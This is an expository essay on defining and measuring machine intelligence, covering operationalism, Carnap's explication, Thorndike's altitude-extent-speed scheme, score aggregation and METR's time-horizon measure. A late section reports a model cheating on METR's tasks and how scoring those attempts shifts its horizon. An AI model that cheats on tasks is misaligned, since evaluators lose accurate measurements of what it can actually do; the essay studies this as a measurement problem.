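# Measuring machine intelligence as distance, speed and tactical use of knowledge, compared with psychometric and AI definitions

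## What a definition of intelligence has to do

Intelligence is the general name for the mental abilities used in reasoning, learning, planning and solving problems. Psychologists have tested it in people since the early twentieth century. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to produce these abilities in machines and also need to measure how intelligent a system is, but they have never agreed on what they are measuring. Some accounts define intelligence by scores on mental tests, others by success at reaching goals in many different settings, and others by how little practice a system needs to master something new. Another proposal divides it into distance, speed and the tactical use of knowledge.

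Disagreement about how to define intelligence has practical effects. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) complains that the press keeps grading AI systems with IQ tests and college entrance exams, as if they were human candidates, and that nobody can say clearly how wide the gap between AI systems and people is. Chen wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether it compares two people or two machines, because otherwise the term would cover two different concepts.

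### Definition, measure and test

A definition states what intelligence is. A measure is a quantity that expresses how much of it a system has, and a test is a procedure that estimates that quantity. People often confuse the three when they talk about intelligence, but seldom when they talk about temperature, because physicists have settled all three for temperature.

Thermodynamic temperature reflects the average thermal energy in each of the independent ways a body's particles can move. That is the definition. The measure is a number of kelvins. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019), the official guide to the unit, ties its size to a constant of nature, Boltzmann's constant $k$: one kelvin is the change in temperature that changes thermal energy by $1.380649 \times 10^{-23}$ joules. Nothing in this implies a particular experiment. One suitable test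 uses sound. In an ideal gas the speed of sound $u$ obeys

$$u^2 = \frac{\gamma k T}{m},$$

where $m$ is the average mass of a molecule and $\gamma$ is a ratio of heat capacities (5/3 for a gas of single atoms), so a physicist who measures $u$ can solve for the temperature $T$. Direct methods of this kind are slow and complicated, and laboratories mostly work with agreed scales instead, which assign temperatures to reproducible events such as the freezing of a pure substance.

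People used thermometers long before they had a definition of temperature, and different thermometers gave different readings. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's history of the subject, compares thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three read 0 at one fixed point and 100 at another, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. More careful readings cannot settle which one is right without a definition of temperature.

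One can also deny that there is anything to settle. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept is only the set of operations that measure it, a view known as operationalism. He accepted that length measured by ruler and length measured by light pulse are therefore, strictly, two concepts. The psychologist Edwin Boring similarly defined intelligence as what the tests test, though Chen notes that he meant this to hold only until further observation allowed a wider definition. But operationalism makes every procedure automatically reliable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. If intelligence is whatever a given test measures, the test cannot mismeasure it, and a second test devised for machines measures something else.

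The type of scale also limits what we can conclude from a measurement. An ordinal scale, such as the one geologists use for the hardness of minerals, gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences are meaningful but ratios are not. An object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as kelvin, has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too. An ordinal scale is enough to call one system more intelligent than another, but calling it twice as intelligent requires a ratio scale, and anyone who makes that claim has to say what counts as zero intelligence.

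### Carnap's four criteria

Everyday words are vague, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap found with "probability". In 1950 he described a procedure called explication, in which we replace a vague concept with an exact one and judge the replacement by how well it serves its purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* uses "planet" as a simple example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto, kept the other eight planets, and gave astronomers a rule for classifying new discoveries.

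Carnap set four requirements for a concept that replaces an everyday one: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Wang applied them to intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and Chen adopted the method.

Similarity means that the new concept should fit most, though not necessarily all, of the cases in which people already use the old word. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they kept most of the ordinary concept and got a better one for biology. Wang argues that a definition of intelligence should apply to a normal human being, since otherwise it is about something else, and that one whose wording excludes animals and machines only redescribes human intelligence. It should also exclude some things, since most people do not call a program that sorts a list intelligent. Chen's example of a definition that lacks similarity is the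 time someone takes to run 100 metres, which anyone can measure exactly but which has nothing to do with the ordinary notion of intelligence.

To be exact, a definition needs rules of use that leave little to interpretation. Wang therefore rejects definitions that rely on "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness", because those words need defining as much as "intelligence" does. Chen adds that when a definition is used to compare people with machines, its key words must mean the same for both. "Arithmetic calculation" meets this condition, but "memory" does not, because an engineer can add memory to a computer but not to a person. Chen also distrusts "broad", "deep" and "complex", because readers can interpret them as loosely as they like. That warning applies directly to any definition that refers to how far knowledge reaches.

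A fruitful concept appears in many laws. Carnap noticed that scientific concepts tend to develop from classes ("warm") through comparisons ("warmer than") to numbers ("25 degrees"), and usually become more fruitful as they do. But being numerical doesn't guarantee that a concept is fruitful. He wrote that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by describing a test exactly, then dropped it because they found no laws that connected it with anything else. Chen applies the requirement by asking whether the test is practical to run and whether systems that do better on it also tend to do better in similar situations outside it. Wang, who wants a definition to guide research, asks whether a designer can use it to decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to leave out.

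Simplicity ranks last. Carnap used it to choose between concepts that do about equally well on the rest.

The four requirements conflict. For example, defining intelligence as speed at solving 1,000 equations is simple and exact, but it leaves out most of what people mean by the word. Wang concedes that researchers weigh the requirements differently and that the final choice is partly subjective. As a minimum, Chen says a definition should not fail badly on any of them.

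On this approach, there is no single correct definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, notes that a vague concept can have several replacements, each for its own purpose. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that to replace an ordinary concept with a scientific one is to "change the subject" and leave the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once stated precisely. Strawson's objection has some force for intelligence. People who ask whether machines are becoming smarter than humans are using the ordinary concept, and a measure far removed from it will not answer their question, however well it ranks machines. Similarity to the ordinary concept therefore remains a requirement, even though it is the hardest one to pin down.

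### Some seventy definitions

The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to gather the ordinary uses of "intelligence" in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, which lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, considered judgement, which he also called good sense, central to intelligence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems.

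Legg and Hutter found that many of these definitions mean the same thing in different words, and identified their recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with its surroundings, relates to how well that individual achieves some goal, and depends on how well the individual can adapt to different goals and surroundings. They condensed these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also formalized it mathematically as universal intelligence.

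The summary obscures a difference between the professions. Half of the 18 definitions from AI researchers contain the word "goal", compared with two of the 35 from psychologists, who write more often about learning, adaptation and abstract thought. Speed is rarer than either emphasis, and only six of the 71 definitions mention it or treat time as a limited resource. One of the six, a statement signed by 52 experts, includes the ability to "learn quickly". Another, by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, describes intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution rapidly in an immense space of possibilities. The first concerns learning quickly, while the second concerns solving problems quickly. A definition that makes speed one of its main parts therefore needs its own argument, because a count of existing definitions gives it little support.

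### Tests of people, and agents in environments

The psychological tradition began with tests. Binet's 1905 test had 30 short tasks, such as counting coins, comparing weights and remembering digits, and it compared each child with others of the same age. The intelligence quotient, or IQ, was originally mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains that psychologists have since given up mental age, and that a modern IQ places a person on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. The single number is based on the observation that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to extract from these correlations a common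 factor they call *g*, for general ability. They also separate fluid ability, which is reasoning on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which is acquired knowledge and skill. A puzzle that asks which abstract shape continues a sequence draws mainly on fluid ability, and a vocabulary test mainly on crystallised ability.

AI researchers start from a more abstract picture, in which an agent acts on an environment. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a rat or a chess program. After each action, the environment gives the agent something new to perceive and a reward, which is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. The cycle then repeats, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. The reward solves a practical problem that Legg and Hutter take from research on animals. Experimenters can't explain a goal to a rat, so they guide it with food,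 and a machine may understand instructions no better. But an agent that scores badly may have been unable to solve the task, or it may never have worked out what the task was.

### Ranking people and comparing kinds

An IQ is a norm-referenced score, which means it measures someone's standing within a population. If psychologists compare the same answer sheet with an abler group, the score falls, although the person has not changed. By contrast, a cup of tea at 350 kelvins has that temperature no matter how hot other objects are. Relative scoring does little harm as long as everyone belongs to the same population.

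Ranking test-takers against a population works poorly for machines. Legg and Hutter conclude that an absolute measure would mean more than a rank, because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and new technology keeps changing the distribution. Chen notes that a rise in IQ from 50 to 55 is small on the human scale but might reflect a large change for machines. Researchers could give AI systems their own bell curve, but a score of 130 would then mean different things for a person and a machine, so the scores could not be used to compare them.

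Even a raw score that hasn't been fitted to a bell curve can mislead when it is used to compare different kinds of candidates. Some intelligence tests include digit recall and mental arithmetic because they distinguish usefully between people, but any ordinary computer can do both easily. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who uses only lights and shapes will underrate them. It is also hard to check whether a test works for different kinds of candidates. Children's scores predict their later success at school, which gives a way to check the test. For animals, Legg and Hutter consider using survival or number of offspring instead, but note that bacteria might then rank as the most intelligent life on Earth.

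### Whether the word explains anything

All this assumes that intelligence is worth measuring. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger XiXiDu, denies this. It discusses claims that a future AI would prevail over people through superior intelligence. XiXiDu suggested removing the word "intelligence" from such a claim, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether the claim becomes any less informative. If it doesn't, the word only labels the outcome without explaining it. A real explanation would specify the algorithm and let someone predict what it will do.

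The first reply under the post compared "intelligent" with "fast", which is equally abstract but still carries information. Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast does not describe its muscles or metabolism, but it rules out a head start or rivals that were not trying. Similarly, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out greater numbers, better weapons and luck.

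The reply works only if there is evidence of intelligence besides the success it is meant to explain, as a later commenter pointed out. Among equally skilled generals, one in sixteen will win four even battles in a row by chance, and such a general can always give a plausible explanation afterwards. His victories alone therefore cannot show that he was intelligent. His record in war games or at chess could, if ability there carries over to battle, which the same commenter doubted. "Fast" meets the condition easily, because anyone can time the cheetah before the race and predict the result. "Intelligent" meets it only if a definition specifies what to observe beforehand and if those observations on some tasks predict performance on others. One candidate is the three-part definition, which borrows terms from motion and defines a system's intelligence as how far its knowledge and ability reach,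 how fast it works or learns, and how well it uses what it knows to choose its actions.

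## Distance, speed and tactics stated exactly

No known published work states the three-part definition in terms of distance, speed and tactics, so these words have no settled meaning, and "distance" and "speed" can each be read in more than one way. Anyone who uses the definition must first choose a reading for each word to meet Chen's requirement of exactness.

### What each word can mean

Distance can mean breadth, which is how many different things a system knows or can do at a given difficulty. A quiz champion who can name every capital city has breadth. Breadth of knowledge is unlikely to be the whole of intelligence, because an encyclopedia holds more facts than any reader but cannot use them. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that knowledge alone is not sufficient, and suggest that Henmon's phrase "knowledge possessed" may reflect the thinking of 1921, before computers with vast storage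 existed.

Distance can also mean difficulty, measured by the hardest tasks a system can do reliably. "Reliably" needs a number, such as nine successes in ten attempts, because a lucky guess can solve a hard problem once. A mathematician who proves deep theorems and knows little else goes far in difficulty but not in breadth. A third meaning is novelty, or how much a task differs from anything the system has met before. A mechanic who has only worked on petrol cars and then repairs a steam engine goes far in novelty, even if the fault is simple.

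Speed can mean working speed or learning efficiency. Working speed is how quickly a system completes tasks it can already do, for example in tasks per hour. Learning efficiency is how little experience a system needs to gain a new skill, given what it started with, and the AI researcher François Chollet based his definition of intelligence on it. A cashier with twenty years of practice may serve customers faster than a trainee who mastered the till in one morning, but the trainee may still be the more efficient learner. Learning efficiency fits the comparison with motion better, because a car's speed is the rate at which it covers distance, and a system extends the reach of its knowledge by learning, not by repeating familiar tasks quickly.

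Tactical use of knowledge is how well a system chooses actions, given its goal and what it already knows. Judging choices against what the system already knows separates tactics from distance. A chess player who falls into a trap she has never seen lacks knowledge, while one who has studied the trap and still falls into it has chosen badly. In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) likewise count a wrong prediction about the world as a failure of knowledge, not of reasoning. They also point out that a system with correct knowledge and unlimited time could find the best action by trying every possibility. A tester therefore has to set a time limit before grading choices. But a slow system can then score badly on tactics just because it is slow, so speed and tactics overlap in the definition unless the tester takes care to separate them.

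Distance can be read in three ways and speed in two, so the definition has six versions, excluding any differences in how to count items of knowledge or grade a choice.

### Altitude, extent and speed

The closest predecessor is *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1927), in which the psychologist Edward Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues divided intellect into altitude, extent and speed. Altitude is how hard a task a person can do, extent is how many tasks of equal difficulty they can do, and speed is how quickly they produce correct answers. Altitude corresponds to difficulty and extent to breadth, which are two of the readings of distance. Thorndike's speed is working speed.

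The intelligence tests of the time mixed the three in unknown amounts. For instance, even when everyone attempted every question, people who finished the easy ones early had time to improve their other answers. Thorndike and colleagues thought such tests useful for rough estimates but wanted separate measurements for rigorous work. They called a task harder for a given group if fewer members could do it, provided that those who succeeded ranked higher in intellect than those who failed. To exclude the effect of speed, they required enough time that allowing more would produce no more successes. Extent was the number of tasks a person could do at one level of difficulty. They thought the order of difficulty might differ for another group of people, or for dogs or chickens, and left it to be determined by experiment.

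They proposed three principles, each qualified by "other things being equal". The first is that a person who can master harder tasks is more intelligent, and they expected psychologists and sensible people in general to accept this. The second, for extent, is that a person who masters more tasks of equal difficulty is more intelligent. They doubted that everyone would agree, because knowing more things is less clearly a sign of intelligence than being able to do harder ones. The third, for speed, is that a person who produces the correct response more quickly is more intelligent. They did not expect people to accept this as an axiom, and noted that lay people and some psychologists objected to giving speed much weight.

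Thorndike and colleagues had the same doubts when they restated the principles as theorems. If one person can do everything another can, plus one more task of equal difficulty, they were willing to call the first person's intellect "better or more useful", but not greater, because that would imply a way to weigh extent against altitude. They first called an intellect that does the same tasks in less time "better", then changed the word to "quicker" to avoid assuming that speed could be weighed against extent or altitude.

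They nevertheless considered altitude by far the most important, because nothing else can replace it. Suppose an employer needs 144 tasks done at some level and the best available worker can do only 72. The employer can hire one person who can do 45 of the remainder and another who can do the last 27. If the best worker does 10 tasks a minute and the job requires 20, five ordinary workers who each do two a minute will make up the difference. But if a task is too hard for the best available worker, hiring more people at or below that worker's level will not get it done. They argued that this fits common sense, since people rank Louis Pasteur far above the most widely competent general practitioner and don't judge Milton by how quickly he could write doggerel.

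This argument shows which ability is hardest for an employer to replace, which may not be the ability that contributes most to intelligence. It also holds only if several people can share the work, as when ten translators finish a book sooner than one would by taking a chapter each. Ten mathematicians cannot finish a proof ten times sooner than one if each step depends on the one before, so speed is also hard to replace in work of that kind.

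Tactics has no separate place in the scheme, although Thorndike and colleagues considered a similar theory, that intellect is the ability to get true knowledge and "use it to the best advantage". They found the theory attractive but too narrow, because people use the word "intellect" for what Pericles and Washington had as well as for what Aristotle and Darwin had. They also declined to reduce intellect to novelty or learning. They wrote that it is very difficult to decide which situations are new to a given person, and that the little data they could find did not show that an hour of learning tests predicted intellect as well as an hour of the existing tests.

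Their scheme produces an inventory of what a person can do. They illustrated it with a grid of 320 tasks, arranged in 20 rows of increasing difficulty with 16 tasks in each. They shaded a square if the person could not do the task and otherwise wrote in the time it took. The height the unshaded squares reach shows altitude, the number of them in a row shows extent, and the times show speed. A summary by Indiana University also lists area, which combines altitude and extent (there called width). If we simply count unshaded squares, a person who can do all 16 tasks in each of the lowest 5 rows and a person who can do 8 tasks in each of the lowest 10 rows both get 80, although the second can do much harder tasks.

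### Adding and multiplying the parts

A single score for intelligence requires a rule for combining the three parts. Suppose system A knows 900 items on a fixed list, does 2 tasks an hour and makes 0.9 of its choices well. System B knows 600 items, does 60 tasks an hour and makes 0.6 of its choices well. The leader depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, with speed per hour | 902.9 | 660.6 | A |
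| Add, with speed per day | 948.9 | 2,040.6 | B |
| Divide each part by its highest value, then add | 2.03 | 2.33 | B |
| Rescale each part from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), then add | 2 | 1 | A |
| Multiply | 1,620 | 21,600 | B |
| Multiply, with speed raised to the power 0.1 | 868 | 542 | A |

The first two rows differ only in the unit of time. Counting tasks per day instead of per hour multiplies the speed figures by 24 and gives B the lead. B overtakes A once the counting period exceeds about 5.2 hours. Tactics also have almost no effect on the hourly sum. If A made every choice badly, its total would fall only from 902.9 to 902, and it would still be ahead.

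The usual remedy is normalisation, converting each part to a common scale before adding. Tofallis (2014), in *Add or multiply?*, shows that the ranking then often depends on which normalisation method is used. In one of his examples, with six candidates and five criteria, the same candidate comes second under two methods and last under two others. The third and fourth rows of the table show the same effect for A and B.

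Normalisation can also make the order of two systems depend on a third. Suppose system C knows 300 items, does 600 tasks an hour and makes 0.3 of its choices well. If we divide each part by its new highest value, A scores 2.00 and B scores 1.43. B scored higher than A before C was added and now scores lower than A, although neither A nor B has changed. Tofallis gives a similar example in which removing the two weakest of five candidates reverses the order of the other three.

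Multiplication avoids the problem of units. Measuring speed per day multiplies both products by 24, so B's score remains about 13.3 times A's. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses this property by combining energy figures from seven benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, with a geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ numbers. Changing the number of items in a benchmark changes every model's figure by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

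A product also falls to zero if any factor is zero. This fits a remark by Thorndike and colleagues that an intellect with no extent at any level, or one that needed infinite time for each task, would produce nothing. But it makes the score very sensitive to how a tester treats failure. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organisations use AI, replaces values below one billionth with one billionth so that the calculation still works.

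Multiplication does not remove the need for weights. In a product they become exponents:

$$\text{score} = D^a \times V^b \times Q^c,$$

where $D$ is distance, $V$ is speed, $Q$ is the quality of choices, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the weights. As Tofallis explains, a weight of 0.1 on speed means that a 1% rise in speed raises the score by about 0.1%. B works 30 times as fast as A, but with this weight its advantage shrinks to a factor of $30^{0.1}$, or about 1.4, and A leads. With the other two weights at 1, the lead changes hands when the weight on speed is about 0.24. Plain multiplication sets every weight to 1, which is as much a choice as 0.1. Anyone who agrees with Thorndike that altitude matters far more than speed has a reason to choose a small exponent for speed, but his argument does not supply the number.

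A product also requires ratio scales. Suppose everyone knows the first 590 items on the list, and a tester decides to count only knowledge beyond them. A now has 310 items and B has 10, so the products are 558 for A and 360 for B. Moving the zero point has therefore reversed their order, even though every weight is still 1. The problem is worse for difficulty, because the rows of Thorndike's grid are only ranks until someone measures how much harder each row is than the last and finds where zero lies.

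Addition and multiplication also treat uneven abilities differently. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which proposes a score for artificial general intelligence, uses a family of averages that includes both. For scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ on a common scale, the average is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The exponent $p$ controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. When $p = 1$, the combined score is the ordinary mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest individual score. For example, a system with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary mean of 0.63, a geometric mean of 0.43 and a lowest score of 0.1. A system that scores 0.5 on everything gets 0.5 on all three measures, so it ranks below the first system on the ordinary mean and above it on the other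 two. The paper recommends calculating the combined score over a range of values of $p$, which shows how much a high average depends on a few strong areas.

AI researchers still mostly use the ordinary mean. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls it the default for several prominent collections of tests and notes the criticism that improvements on different tasks may not be comparable. Choosing between adding and multiplying scores often makes little difference to rankings. In the energy study, rankings by simple addition and by geometric mean had correlations of 0.985 to 0.995. When Tofallis multiplied the raw figures for 83 British business schools, their positions differed by less than one place on average from those in a published table that added normalised scores. The choice matters most when each system is strong where the other is weak, as A and B are.

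Sritriratanarak and Garcia propose the closest AI formula to the three-part definition. In simplified notation, it is

$$I = \alpha K + \frac{\beta P}{\gamma t} + \delta K' + \varepsilon P' - \zeta t'.$$

Here $K$ is how closely the system's internal picture of the world matches the real one, $P$ is how close its chosen actions bring it to its goal, and $t$ is the time it takes to choose them. The primed terms are the changes in these quantities with new experience, so the formula covers both working speed and learning. The final term has a minus sign because a fall in choosing time is an improvement. The Greek letters are weights, whose values the two researchers leave open. Since the formula is a sum, it has the same problem with units as the first two rows of the table. If a tester measures $t$ in minutes instead of seconds, the second term becomes 60 times as large, unless the tester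 also adjusts its weights. Sritriratanarak and Garcia admit the more basic limitation that they have not described how to measure the terms.

### Ranking without weights

Some comparisons need no weights. One system is ahead of another if it is at least as good on every part and better on at least one, which economists call Pareto dominance. Neither A nor B is ahead by this rule, because A knows more and chooses better while B works faster. A would be ahead if engineers raised its speed to 60 tasks an hour without making it worse at anything else.

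This rule follows from the three principles of Thorndike and colleagues, with a fourth for tactics, because each principle compares systems that are equal in everything else. It requires only an ordinal scale for each part, so it does not depend on units. It also agrees with every weighted sum and every product of positive scores, as long as all the weights are positive, so people who disagree about how much speed matters can still accept the result.

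However, the rule leaves many pairs of systems unranked. If three parts vary independently and there are no ties, one system will be ahead of the other on all three in only a quarter of cases. If we count breadth, difficulty, novelty, working speed, learning efficiency and tactics separately, the share falls to one in 32. Real abilities are not independent. Thorndike and colleagues expected a person who can do harder things to do easier ones faster as well, and such a correlation would make clear rankings more common. But Thorndike had published a diagram in Harper's Monthly Magazine (1920) of three people's ability to think about different subjects, in which the person with the highest average fell below the second in several subjects and below the third in two.

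One way to rank more pairs is to count the parts on which each system leads. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats ranking AI models as a kind of election in which each measure is a voter. By majority, A beats B by two parts to one. But the count depends on how we divide the parts. If we split speed into working speed and learning efficiency and B leads on both, they tie. Majorities can also form a cycle. Suppose the order from best to worst is X, Y, Z on distance; Y, Z, X on speed; and Z, X, Y on tactics. Then X beats Y on two parts, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so there is no overall winner.

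A system can also lose under every weighted sum even though no other system is ahead of it on every part. Tofallis describes how this happens to all-rounders. Suppose three systems score 9 and 1, 1 and 9, and 4 and 4 on two parts. Whatever weights we use, at least one of the lopsided systems has a weighted average of 5 or more, while the all-rounder always has 4. But if we multiply the two scores with equal weights, the all-rounder gets 16 and the other two get 9. Pareto dominance does not rank any of the three above another.

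If neither system leads on every part, a tester can still report which weights would rank each one first. For A and B, the ranking changes when the weight on speed is about 0.24.

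## Distance: more knowledge, harder tasks or newer tasks

Measuring distance as breadth of knowledge is difficult because knowledge has no natural units to count. Someone who knows how 20 people rank by height knows 190 facts if every comparison between two people counts as a fact, but only 19 if just the comparisons between neighbours in the ranking count, since the other 171 follow from those. Someone else who knows 100 unrelated historical dates knows less than this person by the first count and more by the second.

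If a tester counts everything that follows from what someone knows, anyone who can add gets credit for infinitely many sums. The tester could instead count only facts that do not follow from others, but that gives no credit for working out consequences, which most people would consider a sign of intelligence.

Tasks are no easier to count. A translator who works between ten languages can do one task if all translation counts as the same task, or 90 if each direction between two languages counts separately. Her neighbour translates only from French to English but also bakes bread, tunes pianos and mends shoes, which makes four tasks by either count. Whether the translator's abilities are much narrower or much broader than her neighbour's therefore depends on how translation is divided into tasks.

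Testers usually avoid this argument by fixing a list of tasks in advance and reporting the share a system can do. The share is exact, but whoever writes the list decides how much each kind of knowledge matters. Legg and Hutter try to avoid an arbitrary list by including every environment a computer could simulate and giving simpler ones more weight.

A printed encyclopedia scores high on facts stored but zero on questions answered. Adding a search program raises the second score greatly, because the program can find the sentence that answers almost any ordinary factual question. But it cannot say which of two rivers a hiker would reach first on a certain route unless an article states the answer, even if the articles give the position of both rivers. A good test of breadth therefore has to include new questions, whose answers nobody has stored, to distinguish the encyclopedia from a geographer.

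### Difficulty in hours of human work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of difficulty for AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, the research nonprofit that developed the measure, publishes estimates for new models.

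METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, METR records two hours. The AI system then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

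METR next fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the logarithm of human time, a step that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to sixteen. We can write the curve as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \log_2\frac{h}{t},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is how long the task takes a person, and $h$ is the 50% horizon. The left side is the log-odds of success, and $\beta$ is how much it falls each time the task doubles in length. When $t$ equals $h$, both sides are zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR reads the horizon off the curve at that point.

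The hours in a time horizon are hours of human work, and METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a system works for two hours, or that it can run that long without supervision.

METR also requires that a task be hard to split among several people. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system can count as a long task, because each repair may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This rule separates difficulty from breadth, much as Thorndike separated altitude from extent.

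### How the success rate changes the horizon

The choice of 50% has a large effect. Suppose a system has a 16-hour horizon at 50%, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.693 with each doubling of task length. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The task therefore has to be two doublings shorter, since 1.386 divided by 0.693 is 2. Halving 16 hours twice gives 4 hours. With this particular slope, the horizon at any success rate is simply 16 hours divided by the odds:

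| Success rate | Odds of success | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 10 minutes |

Real curves can be much flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates for Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. The first figure is nearly eleven times the second, which implies that the log-odds of success fell by only about 0.41 per doubling of task length. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but did about as well as older models at 80%.

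The choice of success rate can also reverse a ranking. A system with a 50% horizon of 108 minutes and the steeper slope of 0.693 would be well behind Opus 4.5 at 50% and level with it at 80%. If both curves held at 95%, it would be ahead, with a horizon of nearly 6 minutes against about 2. People with different uses for a system may reasonably choose different rates. A researcher who can check ten proposed proofs may need only one success, whereas a payroll office cannot tolerate errors in one run out of five.

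The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success does not measure reliable performance. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he adds that models could still improve a lot on METR's existing tasks if the standard rises to 80% or 95%. METR replies that horizons at 50% and 80% have grown very similarly, and expects the same at higher success rates. But a measurement at 99% would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it. METR's reply supports its claim about the rate of growth but does not answer Marcus's point about the level of performance.

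### What METR found in 2026

The horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate its horizon, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the upper limit of its ability is unclear.

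For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, the estimate is "at least 16 hours". METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that 31 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged set would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates.

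Errors in the task lengths also distort the curve. If someone labels a two-hour task as eight hours, a system may complete it easily, which makes the fitted curve too flat. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it could not rule out corrections anywhere from 0 to 60% for the former and 0 to 50% for the latter. The central estimates would change the 50% horizon in the table's example from 16 hours to about 11, and the 80% horizon from 4 hours to nearly 5.

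The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The apparent doubling time of the horizon since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the problem of the fixed list affects difficulty as well as breadth.

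Cheating produced an even larger spread for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's usual rule is to count an attempt that cheats as a failure. METR (2026) obtained three results, depending on the rule:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

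METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several long tasks that would have helped most to locate the horizon. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring whether the model does the work as instructed, but it may understate ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to complete the task honestly.

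Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Longer tasks should help find where the strongest models start to fail. Timing people on them also costs more, which is presumably why METR already relied so heavily on estimates.

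### Whether human time suits machines

Tasks that take a person a long time can be easy for a machine. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 small multiplications, plus the additions, but a cheap computer does it almost instantly. If the order of difficulty is different for AI systems, as Thorndike and colleagues thought it might be for other species, then a time horizon based on how long tasks take people is a poor scale for measuring those systems.

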